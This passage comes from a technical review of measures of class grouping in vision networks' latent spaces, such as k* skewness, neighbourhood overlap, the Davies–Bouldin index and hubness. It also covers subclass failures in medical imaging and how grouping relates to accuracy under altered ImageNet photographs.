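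The number of images also matters. For the last layer of the ViT, the number of components rose from 13 with 50 images to 464 with 2,000, although there were always ten classes. Athreya and Rosen drew unequal numbers of images from each class. In one long-tailed sample, classes with at least 15 images had on average 91% of them in their largest cluster, compared with 77% for classes with five or fewer, while the network's accuracy stayed near 96%. Purity and homogeneity can therefore distinguish splitting from mixing only where the clusters are reasonably large, and a comparison between networks requires equal samples.

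### The soft nearest neighbour loss

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, do without clusters. Suppose each image draws one of the other images at random, and nearby images are much more likely to come up than distant ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of drawing an image with the same label, averaged over the b images in a batch:

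ℓ(T) = −(1/b) · Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₘ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₘ‖²/T) ]

Here xᵢ is the vector of image i. The sum over m includes every other image, and the sum over j includes only those with the same label as i. The temperature T sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. To avoid choosing a temperature, Frosst and colleagues take the lowest loss over all temperatures. A loss of zero means no mixing. A very high temperature makes all draws equally likely, so for c classes of equal size the lowest loss cannot be much above ln c, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

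The loss does not detect clean splits. In the split arrangement, every animal has one of its own kind at distance 1 and none of the other kind closer than 4. At T = 1 the loss is already below a millionth, so the arrangement scores as well as the compact one. The mixed arrangement has a lowest loss of about 0.79, the value it would have if distance played no part. Frosst and colleagues point out this limitation. When they gave each class two separate groups and moved the points to minimise the loss, both groups remained.

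The measure misses the split partly because it uses the most favourable temperature. At T = 100, the cat at position 0 has a 99% chance of drawing another cat in the compact arrangement but only about a 50% chance in the split one. A fixed, high temperature would therefore reveal the split, but the measure would no longer distinguish splitting from mixing.

A high loss in a hidden layer isn't necessarily a fault. Frosst and colleagues tracked the last block of a ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-10. The loss fell throughout training in the final layer, but in the layers before it, the loss fell at first and then rose. They suggest that these earlier layers were learning features that several classes share.

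### Neighbourhood overlap

A simpler approach is to count. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, take the k nearest neighbours of each image and calculate the share that have the same label. Averaged over all N images, this is the neighbourhood overlap with the labels:

χ = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/k) · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the k nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. Gᵢⱼ is 1 if the two images share a label, and 0 otherwise. One neighbour with a different label lowers a neighbourhood's score by only 1/k, but it can end the count for k* immediately.

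Doimo and colleagues applied this to a ResNet152 and 90,000 of its ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 classes. They set k to 30, a tenth of the class size. Random mixing would give an overlap of about 0.003. The measured overlap was only 0.10 at layer 142, then jumped to 0.72 over the last few layers. It also rose sharply near the end in other ResNets and in older VGG networks. These averages hide wide variation between images. At layer 151, some images had almost only neighbours of their own class, while others had almost none.

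The overlap detects a split only when k is large enough. For k = 1, it is 1 in the split arrangement and at most 0.2 in the mixed one. For k = 3, it is 0.33 in the split arrangement and 0.37 or 0.40 in the mixed one, depending on how a tie is broken. A low overlap therefore indicates mixing when k is small, but could indicate either mixing or splitting when k is large. With k = 30 and 300 images per class, a class could split into nine pure, widely separated pieces and still score 1.

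The measure also captures only how well the grouping matches the given labels. Doimo and colleagues found that images group by broad kind in the middle layers and by individual class only later. Overlap with the 300 class labels is therefore low in the middle layers, even though the latent space already has a meaningful structure.

### The Davies–Bouldin index

David Davies and Donald Bouldin introduced their index in 1979 to judge the output of clustering algorithms. To use it on a latent space, treat each class as a cluster. mlr3cluster's *mlr measures clust.davies bouldin*, a page of software documentation, defines it as

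DB = (1/K) · Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ + sⱼ)/dᵢⱼ

K is the number of clusters, sᵢ is the average distance from the points in cluster i to their centre, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of clusters i and j. For each cluster, the measure counts only the other cluster it overlaps with most. Lower values are better, and the minimum is zero.

Unlike neighbour lists, the index responds to how tightly a class is packed. But it reduces each class to a centre and a spread, so splitting can raise it more than mixing does, even when every nearest neighbour has the right label. The index is 0.13 for the compact arrangement and 5.8 for the mixed one. In the split arrangement, the cats and the dogs are both centred at 10.5, so the distance between their centres is zero and the index is infinite. Moving all the dogs half a step to the right lowers it to about 24, still four times the value for thorough mixing.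 Anfossi and Chicco (2026) tested the index on synthetic and medical data and found it also sensitive to unequal cluster sizes, non-compact clusters and high dimensions, all of which can occur in latent spaces.

### Hubs and what they do to k*

Hubness is also based on neighbour lists and is easy to confuse with the skewness of k*. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defines Nₖ(x) as the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours, and hubness as the skewness of Nₖ. Every list has k entries, so the average of Nₖ is always k, but a few points, called hubs, may appear in a great many lists. Antihubs appear in very few or none. The skewness formula is the same as for γ, but k* describes an image's own list, while Nₖ counts its appearances in other images' lists. Hubness can also be computed without labels.

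Hubness tends to grow with dimension. For 10,000 random points in a cube, with k = 5 and Euclidean distance, Radovanović and colleagues measured a skewness of 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Points near the centre of the data are closer to the others on average, and this effect is stronger in high dimensions. Across 50 real datasets, the correlation between dimension and hubness was 0.62. Intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions needed to describe the data, matters more. In tests on several datasets, removing dimensions with PCA barely changed hubness until few were left.

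*GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, describes two measures that are easier to picture than skewness. One compares how often the top 1% of points appear in neighbour lists with how often the average point does. The other is the share of points that appear in no list.

Trained vision networks can have extreme hubs. In a middle layer of the ResNet152, Doimo and colleagues found that one image appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbourhoods. If each neighbourhood had 30 members, as in their label measurements, the average image appeared in only 30 neighbourhoods. The hubs were mostly simple images, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background.

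A hub belongs to only one class, so it can end the k* count for images in many other classes at once. Suppose a perfectly grouped class has 50 images, all with a k* value of 1. A hub from another class then becomes the fifth neighbour of 45 of them, and ranks behind all the classmates for the other five. The 45 values drop to 0.1, the mean falls to 0.19, and γ goes from undefined to 2.67, so a single image makes the whole class count as fractured. The same hub would lower the neighbourhood overlap for k = 30 by only about 0.03.

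It is unclear how much this affects published k* results. The most extreme hubs were in the layer where the intrinsic dimension peaked, so the distortion is probably larger in the middle of a network than at the logits. Hubs do not create mixing by themselves. Radovanović and colleagues counted "bad" appearances, where a point occurs in the neighbour list of a point with a different label. Across their datasets, the total correlated strongly with how often clusters contained several classes (0.85) but not with hubness. In high dimensions, though, the bad appearances tend to concentrate on the hubs, which can distort k*. A simple check would be to remove the images with the most bad appearances and recalculate k*.

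HOLE links all points within a fixed distance of each other. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur in graphs built this way, although a centrally placed image could still connect two groups.

### Fractured functions

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses "fractured" in a different sense. Its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis is about how a network computes something, not where it places images. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected, redundant mechanisms, such as doing arithmetic one way for physics and another way for calculus. It is entangled if functions that should be independent interfere with each other, so that, for example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage in the background.

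Their main experiment compares two small networks that output the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the behaviour of every internal neuron can also be drawn as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained to reproduce the picture by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. The evolved network builds the skull from orderly, reusable parts, while the trained one is disorganised inside. Varying single weights changed meaningful features of the picture far more cleanly in the evolved network.

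That is good evidence that very different internals can produce identical outputs. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that this extends to large models, but their experiment involves no classes or clusters of images. A vision network could place all cats in one tight group and still recognise them through redundant mechanisms, one for faces and another for tails, so k* skewness would not be evidence for or against the hypothesis. Frosst and colleagues use "entangled" in a different sense, for classes that mix in the latent space.

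### Fragmented decision regions

A third line of work looks at the labels a network gives to points between images. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), by Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, treats three images as points in pixel space and takes the plane through them. The network then labels a grid of points on the plane, most of which are blends that don't look like real photographs. Each connected area with one label is a decision region, and many small regions mean the plane is fragmented.

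Fragmentation is related to double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the training labels replaced at random. Test error reached a first minimum at width 4, peaked at width 10 and then fell steadily as width increased towards the standard 64. The peak lies near the point where a network is just large enough to fit its training data, including the wrong labels. The decision regions broke into many small pieces near this point and were much smoother by width 20. With clean labels, the regions changed little beyond width 4.

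In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) confirmed the pattern by counting regions on 500 planes per network, each passing through three training images of the same class. The count rose and fell with test error. They found the same trend on planes in the hidden layers, with fewer regions in deeper layers. These hidden-layer counts are taken in latent space, but they still describe the network's outputs for artificial points rather than the positions of real images.

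They also tested whether fragmentation predicts the gap between training and test accuracy in networks of varied design, using a public benchmark where higher scores are better. The number of regions scored an average of 17.0 over the four held-out tasks, with scores ranging from 2.5 to 37.1. The share of each plane covered by foreign classes did better, at 25.9. A measure that incorporates the Davies–Bouldin index scored 22.9. The best measure, based on the distance from images to the decision boundary, scored 27.3. These results concern ordinary test accuracy and do not show that fragmentation predicts performance on altered images or new classes.

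The table sets out what each measure responds to when labels and distances are given.

| Measure | Splitting | Mixing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness of k* | only some splits | yes, if thorough | same label for different faults; sensitive to strays and hubs |
| Purity | no | yes, if clusters are large enough | always 1 for single points |
| Homogeneity | yes | only indirectly | always 1 when everything forms one cluster |
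| Soft nearest neighbour loss, lowest over T | no, if pieces are pure | yes | ignores the number of pieces |
| Neighbourhood overlap | only if pieces are small relative to k | yes | result depends on k |
| Davies–Bouldin index | often | yes | cannot tell the two apart |
| Hubness | no | no | uses no labels |
| Fragmentation of decision regions | no | no | describes predictions between images |

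## Which examples count as one concept

Grouping measures take the labels as given, but people choose which examples count as one concept, and a different choice can change the result even if the points stay the same. Suppose three beagles are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, three wolves at 5, 6 and 7, and three poodles at 10, 11 and 12. If beagles and poodles share the label "dog", the third-nearest neighbour of every dog is a wolf. Every dog's k* value is then 3/6, or 0.5, and the class is in two pieces. If each breed has its own label, the dogs' values rise to 1. They are also 1 if all nine animals are labelled "canine" and nothing else is nearby.

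### Dogs, airplanes and bicycles

The same problem may affect a published result. In the ResNet-50's logits, dogs were fractured, with a γ of 2.88, while airplanes were clustered, with a γ of −0.84. The network still labelled 76 of the 80 dogs and all 80 airplanes correctly. In a dog's list of neighbours, the first image that wasn't a dog came at about place 11 on average, far earlier than the first non-airplane in an airplane's list.

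The training labels could explain the difference. ImageNet splits dogs into more than a hundred breed classes, and training rewards the network for separating them, whereas passenger planes all share the class "airliner". A dog may therefore end up closer to a cat or a bear than to dogs of most other breeds. Kotyan and colleagues did not test this interpretation.

Their figures support this explanation only in part. Dogs were fractured in all four networks they compared, which all label the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. But bicycles, which have only two ImageNet classes, were also fractured in the ResNet-50, while elephants, which have three, were clustered. Dogs may instead be fractured because the sixteen everyday classes include cats and bears, which look like dogs, but little that looks like an airplane.

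The best test would be to retrain a ResNet-50 on the same images with all the breeds merged into one class, then recompute the k* values for the same 80 dogs. If their mean rose sharply and γ fell, while other classes stayed much the same, the breed labels would be responsible. Merging would make "dog" about a hundred times larger than any other class, so a second network should be trained with the merged class cut down to normal size. The rival explanation is easier to check, by removing the cats and bears from the test set and recomputing k*.

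### Merging and splitting labels on purpose

Nobody appears to have run this test on the dogs, but Yang, Steinhardt and Hu made both kinds of change to the labels of CIFAR-10 in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023). They first merged its ten classes into five unrelated pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. Complete neural collapse would put airplanes and dogs in the same place. At a coarse scale, the images did form five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes and were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

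To measure how much of the original labelling survived, Yang and colleagues reduced each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE and divided it into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. A linear probe trained with these groups as labels reached more than 93% accuracy on test images from the ten original classes, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, but it didn't receive the original labels, so it can't have made the clusters match them. The result was helped by setting the number of groups to two per class and by scoring the best match between groups and class names.

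They then did the opposite and split each original class at random into two, which gave 20 labels. The images first formed ten clusters, one per original class. Later in training the random halves moved apart, although they stayed closer to each other than to other classes. Labels alone can therefore divide a class, which supports the interpretation of the dogs. But the random halves have no visible difference, so a network can separate them only by memorising training images. That division should not carry over to new images, whereas a division between breeds could, because breeds look different.

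A network trained on merged classes does not always keep the original classes separate. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 natural groups of five classes each, and in a ResNet-18 trained on those groups, bicycles mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. Buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from the two-wheelers. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the original classes separated much better. This evidence comes from t-SNE plots, so it is weaker than the evidence from the probe. The effect also appeared in DenseNet but not in VGG, so it depends on the network.

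Yang and colleagues also prove that subclusters can arise in a much simpler case. Their data come from four well-separated Gaussian clouds, two for each label. After gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer, points from the same cloud are far closer together than points from different clouds with the same label. The proof requires many more input dimensions than training points, so it doesn't directly explain the CIFAR-10 result.

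The k* values can easily miss this kind of structure, since they stay high when no other class lies between the subclusters.

### Subclasses on which networks fail

The hidden parts did no harm in those experiments, but they can in medical images. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the patients without one most need a diagnosis.

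AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found similar gaps in other image sets. In one, 95% of land birds appear against land and 95% of water birds against water, and a network trained in the ordinary way often mislabels birds on the unusual background. In another, the network has to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond faces are men's. The table combines results from both teams.

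| Task and measure | Weak subclass | All images | Weak subclass only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird, accuracy | birds on the unusual background | 97.3% | 63.3% |
| Blond or not, accuracy | blond men | 95.7% | 40.3% |
| Skin lesion benign or malignant, AUC | lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.957 | 0.875 |
| Collapsed lung, AUC | no chest drain | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Abnormal bone or joint, AUC | degenerative disease | 0.91 | 0.76 |
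| Hip fracture, share detected | subtle fractures | 98.1% | 90.0% |

These figures are ordinary test accuracy, broken down by subclass. Differences between them become a problem of label-preserving shift if the mix of subclasses changes, for instance if a hospital uses the lung network mainly on untreated patients.

Sohoni and colleagues argue that such subclasses should be visible in the latent space. A network's answer depends only on where an image lies in that space. If two subclasses had exactly the same distribution there, the network would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy implies that they are at least partly separate. Separate subclasses need not differ in accuracy, since two parts of a class can be far apart and both be classified correctly.

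Clustering a network's vectors does not always reveal the subclass it handles badly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means to the vectors for each class and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster. For the bone and joint X-rays, degenerative disease was about equally common in both clusters. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering often missed small groups, and developed a method that starts with too many clusters and discards the spurious ones. Even with this method, the cluster that best captured the blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster.

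Rough clusters were still useful. Sohoni and colleagues trained a new network to minimise its loss on whichever cluster it handled worst. This raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 63.3% to 76.2% for the birds and from 40.3% to 53.7% for hair colour, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. It brought no clear gain on the skin lesions. Training with the true subclass labels raised accuracy on the worst hair-colour subclass to 89.3%, so much of the remaining gap came from poor clusters. Using clusters from a different, pretrained network raised that accuracy to 87.3%.

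For the skin lesions, clustering revealed a division the researchers had not labelled in advance. About half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, the images without a patch split further. At least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster.

### Concepts defined by examples

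Some concepts, such as "striped", are not classes. To find out whether a network represents "striped", a researcher can collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and pass both through the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the standard method, which trains a linear classifier to separate the vectors that the two sets produce at a chosen layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is called the concept activation vector. Moving an image's vector in this direction should make the network represent the image as more striped.

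The method assumes that a flat boundary can separate a concept's examples from the rest. This is weaker than assuming that the examples form one cluster, because tigers and zebras could form two distant clusters on the same side of the boundary. But *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) points out that the assumption can fail even when the network separates all its classes perfectly.

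Four classes could sit at the corners of a square, with tigers at (0, 0), lions at (1, 0), zebras at (1, 1) and cows at (0, 1). Each class is linearly separable from the others because a straight line can cut off any one corner, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The tiger and zebra positions add up to (1, 1), and so do the lion and cow positions, so any linear score has the same average for the striped animals as for the plain ones. Therefore, no threshold can put both striped animals above it and both plain ones below.

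Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. Their starting point is a density,

ρ(h) = (1/N) · Σ κ(h, pₙ) − (1/N) · Σ κ(h, qₙ)

where h is a point in the latent space, the pₙ are the N examples with the concept, the qₙ are N examples without it, and κ is a kernel, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The density is positive where examples of the concept dominate. On the square, with κ = exp(−d²) for points at distance d, it is about 0.2 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.2 at the other two. The concept thus occupies two separate areas, which the method allows. To avoid comparing each new image with every example, they use a support vector classifier, which draws a similar curved boundary from a subset of the examples.

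They tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of birds, with concepts such as "loop" for digits and wing colour for birds. For each concept, they trained one classifier with a flat boundary and one with a curved boundary on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested both on 100 new examples. The classifiers with curved boundaries were substantially more accurate, especially in the deepest layers. In two middle layers of the bird network, though, some of the classifiers did no better than chance.

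Crabbé and van der Schaar also scored how strongly each class was associated with each concept, and compared the scores with the share of the class's images that human annotators labelled as showing the concept. The correlation for their regions was 1.00 on digits and 0.86 on birds, compared with 0.60 and 0.52 for concept activation vectors. The comparison favours the regions because their score is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region, which is nearly what the annotators counted. The score for concept activation vectors measures how often moving towards the concept makes the class more likely.

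The accuracy result is fairer, but it does not establish that concepts form several clusters, because a single crescent-shaped group also needs a curved boundary. Telling the two apart would require looking for gaps among a concept's examples.

### One region or several

In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) computed a separate vector for each image, chosen to distinguish the pixels of, say, a car from the background, and then clustered the vectors. In several of the six networks they studied, cars split into near, middle-distance and far groups. A single vector for all cars would average over these groups and hide the differences between them. Some concepts also overlapped, such as bicycles and motorcycles.

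That is fairly direct evidence of several groups, with two reservations. Mikriukov and colleagues chose by hand where to cut the tree of clusters for cars, and each vector depends on the background as well as the object. A group of "far" cars may partly be a group of cars on wide roads. They intended the vectors to capture this context, but including it makes the vectors less suitable for deciding whether the concept itself is split.

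A test based on lines between images can miss the gaps. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) took pairs of images that a network puts in the same class and checked whether the points on the straight line between them also belong to that class. In the layer that feeds the classifier they always do, because each class score is linear. If the score for "dog" is higher than the score for "cat" at both ends of a line, it is also higher everywhere in between, even if there are no images there.

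The second test links each image to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest chain of links between two images of the same class. The score is the percentage of images along the chain that belong to that class. In the same final layer, it was below 100%, sometimes far below. A low score can mean that the class is split or that there are too few images to link up. Across images, sound, text and other data, a pretrained network's scores on both tests correlated only weakly with how well it recognised the same classes after further training (0.22 and 0.24).

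Two papers from 2026 seem to support a simpler picture. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) studied a diffusion model that generates images from text. It found that the activations for each concept formed one tight group, with horse, pony and donkey close together and castle far away. But the 50 prompts for each concept came from shared templates in which only the concept word changed, so tight groups are unsurprising, and the evidence for them is a UMAP plot. The experiment could not have found a division within a concept, like the one between near and far cars.

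*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence, but for a shared direction. In models that answer questions about images, adding a single colour vector changed the colour the model identified, whatever the object's shape. Examples of the same colour could still form several groups. If red circles lie at r + c and red squares at r + s, the same vector r makes both red, but the two groups are far apart whenever c and s are.

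### When a split is a fault

Whether a split within a class is an error depends on how the network handles each group. The split between collapsed lungs with and without drains is clearly an error, because the network performs much worse on those without, and the drain is a treatment, not part of the disease. This split reflects the network's reliance on the drain, so merging the two groups in the latent space would help only if the network also learned to recognise the disease without the drain.

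When a concept splits into pieces, the split is useful detail if the pieces correspond to real differences and accuracy is equally high on all of them. For example, airplanes and dogs shared a label in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but a simple probe could still tell them apart. Near and far cars would be another example if the network detects both equally well. This does not establish how much such detail matters for transfer to new classes.

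Changing a network's latent space can't correct a bad label, whether the label groups things with nothing in common, like cats and ships, or is wrong. Mikriukov and colleagues found objects labelled both "car" and "truck", which put nearly identical vectors in two concepts. In the bone and joint X-rays, the original labels marked only 60% of the images with degenerative disease as abnormal, which partly explains the low AUC there.

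The published figures don't show which case applies to the dogs. Accuracy by breed would show whether the four errors fall on particular kinds of dog, but four errors are too few to conclude much from, so a larger set would be needed. The breed labels also can't explain fracturing in general, because most of ImageNet's own 1,000 classes, which the ResNet-50 was trained on, counted as fractured too.

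## Grouping and accuracy measured on the same images

The simplest way to test whether grouping matters is to measure how well a network groups a set of images and how many of them it labels correctly. Studies that do this usually find that grouping and accuracy rise together. This is weaker evidence that grouping matters than it seems, because a network that mislabels an image has usually also placed it among images of another class.

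### Ordinary ImageNet photographs

Kotyan and colleagues computed k* values for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of the 1,000 classes. Their main comparison covers ResNet-50, its larger relative ResNeXt-101, the compact network EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer (ViT). The more accurate the network, the fewer classes it fractured, from 935 for ResNet-50 to 604 for the ViT.

Four networks is a very small sample, and two of them have almost the same accuracy. The paper also reports figures for two other ordinarily trained networks, which serve as baselines for its adversarially trained ones. The table lists all six in order of accuracy.

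| Network | Accuracy | Fractured classes | Clustered classes | Mean k* | Γ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (baseline) | 75.5% | 652 | 199 | 0.26 | 2.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 935 | 9 | 0.12 | 4.21 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.6% | 865 | 31 | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 840 | 55 | 0.15 | 3.76 |
| ViT | 81.1% | 604 | 243 | 0.28 | 1.86 |
| WideResNet-50 (baseline) | 81.4% | 650 | 215 | 0.26 | 2.13 |

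ViT-B doesn't fit the pattern, because it is the least accurate of the six networks but has 283 fewer fractured classes than ResNet-50. The rank correlation between accuracy and the number of fractured classes is −1 for the original four networks and −0.6 for all six. With six networks, a correlation of −0.6 or lower would occur by chance about one time in eight.

Comparing classes within a single network gives firmer evidence. ResNet-50 correctly labels 74.9% of the images in its fractured classes, 94.0% in its overlapped classes and 97.1% in its clustered classes. The order is the same in all six networks. Each class has only 50 images, so one image changes its accuracy by two points, but most of these averages cover dozens or hundreds of classes. The differences don't establish that fracturing causes errors, because some ImageNet classes have close lookalikes, such as similar breeds of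 terrier. A lookalike would both lead to misclassifications and place images with a different label among a class's neighbours.

### Why the two are bound to be related

A classifier computes its scores from an image's position in the latent space, so images at nearly the same point get the same label. If the network labels a dog "cat", the dog probably lies among the cats, where its nearest neighbours have a different true label, so its own k* value is low. The dog also ends the k* count for the cats around it, so one error can lower many k* values.

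A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose a network has accuracy a, and the images it misclassifies are spread evenly through the regions of the classes it assigns them to. A share 1 − a of the images in any region then belong to other classes. On average, the first of these in a correctly classified image's list of neighbours comes at about place 1/(1 − a), which is place 4 for an accuracy of 76%, place 5 for 81% and place 20 for 95%. So k* would correlate with accuracy even if grouping had no importance of its own.

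The measured values are higher than this estimate, at about place 6 for ResNet-50 and place 14 for the ViT. Errors tend to gather at the edges of classes, and some classes have hardly any, so other images have long runs of neighbours from their own class. But a five-point difference in accuracy changes the estimate by only one place, and the two networks differ by eight. ViT-B also reaches place 13 with lower accuracy than ResNet-50. So k* reflects something besides accuracy, which may or may not be useful.

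The link can also break, both for classes in several pure pieces and for those that an adversarial attack moves as a whole.

### One accuracy, several layers

In ResNet-50, all 1,000 classes were fractured at the two earliest layers that Kotyan and colleagues examined. The number fell to 998 at the last convolution and 837 at the average-pooling layer that feeds the classifier, then rose to 935 at the logits.

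The rise from 837 to 935 classes does not change accuracy, but it is larger than the 70-class difference between ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 at the logits.

Kotyan and colleagues conclude that the logit layer breaks up regions where classes overlap, but the change may be smaller than the class counts suggest. Mean k* fell only from 0.13 to 0.12, and the number of clustered classes rose from 6 to 9. At the pooling layer, the 157 overlapped classes had an average γ of 0.35, not far below the 0.5 threshold, so a slight change in the shape of their k* distributions could have relabelled many of them.

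The larger change comes just before, between the last convolution and the pooling layer, where mean k* rises from 0.05 to 0.13. Pooling averages each feature over all positions in the photograph. Before pooling, two pictures of the same animal may be far apart only because the animal stands on the left in one and on the right in the other.

### An earlier attempt, using training images

The idea of predicting accuracy from grouping is older than k*. In a 2020 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, entrants had to rank networks by their generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. They had the networks and their training images but no test images. All the networks had about the same training accuracy, so ranking them by gap amounts to ranking them by test accuracy, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points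 out.

Natekar and Sharma (2020) won with a measure described in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. It multiplies the Davies–Bouldin index of the training classes by the network's error rate in classifying blended images, each made by averaging two training images from the same class.

This design avoids much of the circularity. The networks labelled nearly all their training images correctly, so errors alone could not explain differences in how they grouped those images. The test accuracy came from new images of the same kind, so this tests ordinary generalisation, not generalisation under distribution shift.

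The index did not do well by itself. At the first layer, which Natekar and Sharma considered the safest choice when networks have different designs, it scored 1.76 on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 7.98 on networks trained on photographs of house numbers. At the third layer from the end, it scored 25.22 and 22.19. Entrants knew the right answers for these public tasks, so the choice of the better layer may partly reflect hindsight. The product of the index and the blending test scored 0.00 and 32.05 on the same two tasks, and between 9.24 and 43.99 on the four tasks that decided the competition.

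The scores also don't show the direction of the relationship, because they use mutual information, which measures how closely two quantities are related but not whether one rises or falls as the other rises. Natekar and Sharma may be right to take the result to mean that compact, well-separated classes help generalisation, but a measure that ranked every pair of networks in the wrong order would also get a high score.

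A rival entry, *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020), measured how labels vary across graphs of the latent space. The team first used these scores alone, then added blended images to help the method transfer between sets of tasks. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) likewise describes the winning method as a combination of clustering and accuracy on blended images. The competition therefore offers some support for using grouping as part of a forecast, but little for using it alone.

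### Cropped, rotated, noisy and repainted photographs

To test label-preserving shift, Kotyan and colleagues altered the ImageNet photographs and passed them through the same ResNet-50, which had not been trained on such changes. They cropped each photograph to its centre and enlarged it, rotated it, added random noise, or replaced its texture with a painting style. The table shows some of the results.

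| Photographs | Accuracy | Mean k* | Γ′ | Fractured classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.2% | 0.12 | 4.21 | 935 |
| Noise of strength 0.05 | 73.2% | 0.10 | 4.55 | 956 |
| Noise of strength 0.18 | 56.5% | 0.06 | 5.73 | 991 |
| Noise of strength 0.38 | 24.5% | 0.03 | 6.73 | 1,000 |
| Noise of strength 1.00 | 1.5% | 0.02 | 6.98 | 1,000 |
| Central 220 pixels | 67.8% | 0.08 | 5.05 | 985 |
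| Central 140 pixels | 54.4% | 0.05 | 6.03 | 997 |
| Central 60 pixels | 15.8% | 0.02 | 6.91 | 1,000 |
| Rotated by 30° | 53.8% | 0.07 | 5.42 | 983 |
| Rotated by 90° | 51.0% | 0.06 | 5.87 | 988 |
| Rotated by 150° | 29.2% | 0.04 | 6.37 | 997 |
| Repainted | 20.2% | 0.02 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

Within each kind of change, Γ′ rises as accuracy falls. Much of this again comes from the built-in relationship between grouping and accuracy. At the strongest noise, mean k* is 0.02, the lowest value possible with 50 images per class, because almost every image's nearest neighbour belongs to another class. That is almost unavoidable when the network gets only 1.5% of the images right. The number of fractured classes is of little use here because it stays between 983 and 1,000 while accuracy falls from 54% to 1.5%.

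Kotyan and colleagues infer that networks treat altered images as different from the originals and from each other. The k* values support only the second part of this inference, because they compare altered images with other images altered in the same way. They don't measure the distance between an image and its original.

For the sixteen everyday classes, grouping sometimes deteriorated well before accuracy did. With noise of strength 0.12, ResNet-50 still recognised 76 of the 80 airplanes (95%), but the class had gone from clustered to fractured, with its mean k* dropping from 0.57 to 0.20 and its γ rising from −0.84 to 1.46. At a strength of 0.38, the network recognised only 15% of the airplanes, so for this class the earlier drop in k* might have served as a warning.

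The bicycle images showed no such warning sign. Their mean k* fell only from 0.15 to 0.12 between clean photographs and noise of strength 0.18, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 83.8%. Their k* values were already low on clean photographs, so they had little room to fall.

Another experiment kept the architecture fixed and changed the training images. One ResNet-50 was trained on ordinary photographs, another on repainted ones and a third on both. On ordinary photographs, their accuracies were 76.2%, 60.2% and 74.6%, in that order, and their Γ′ values were 4.21, 5.80 and 4.38. On repainted photographs, the accuracies were 20.2%, 54.1% and 48.0%, and the Γ′ values were 6.91, 6.24 and 6.41. On both sets, the more accurate networks had lower Γ′.

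Among the three networks, those that grouped ordinary photographs better were worse at recognising repainted ones. This is unsurprising, because two of the three had trained on repainted images. But it does mean that how well a network groups images depends partly on the images, so a score measured on one set can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Do classes shatter or mix?

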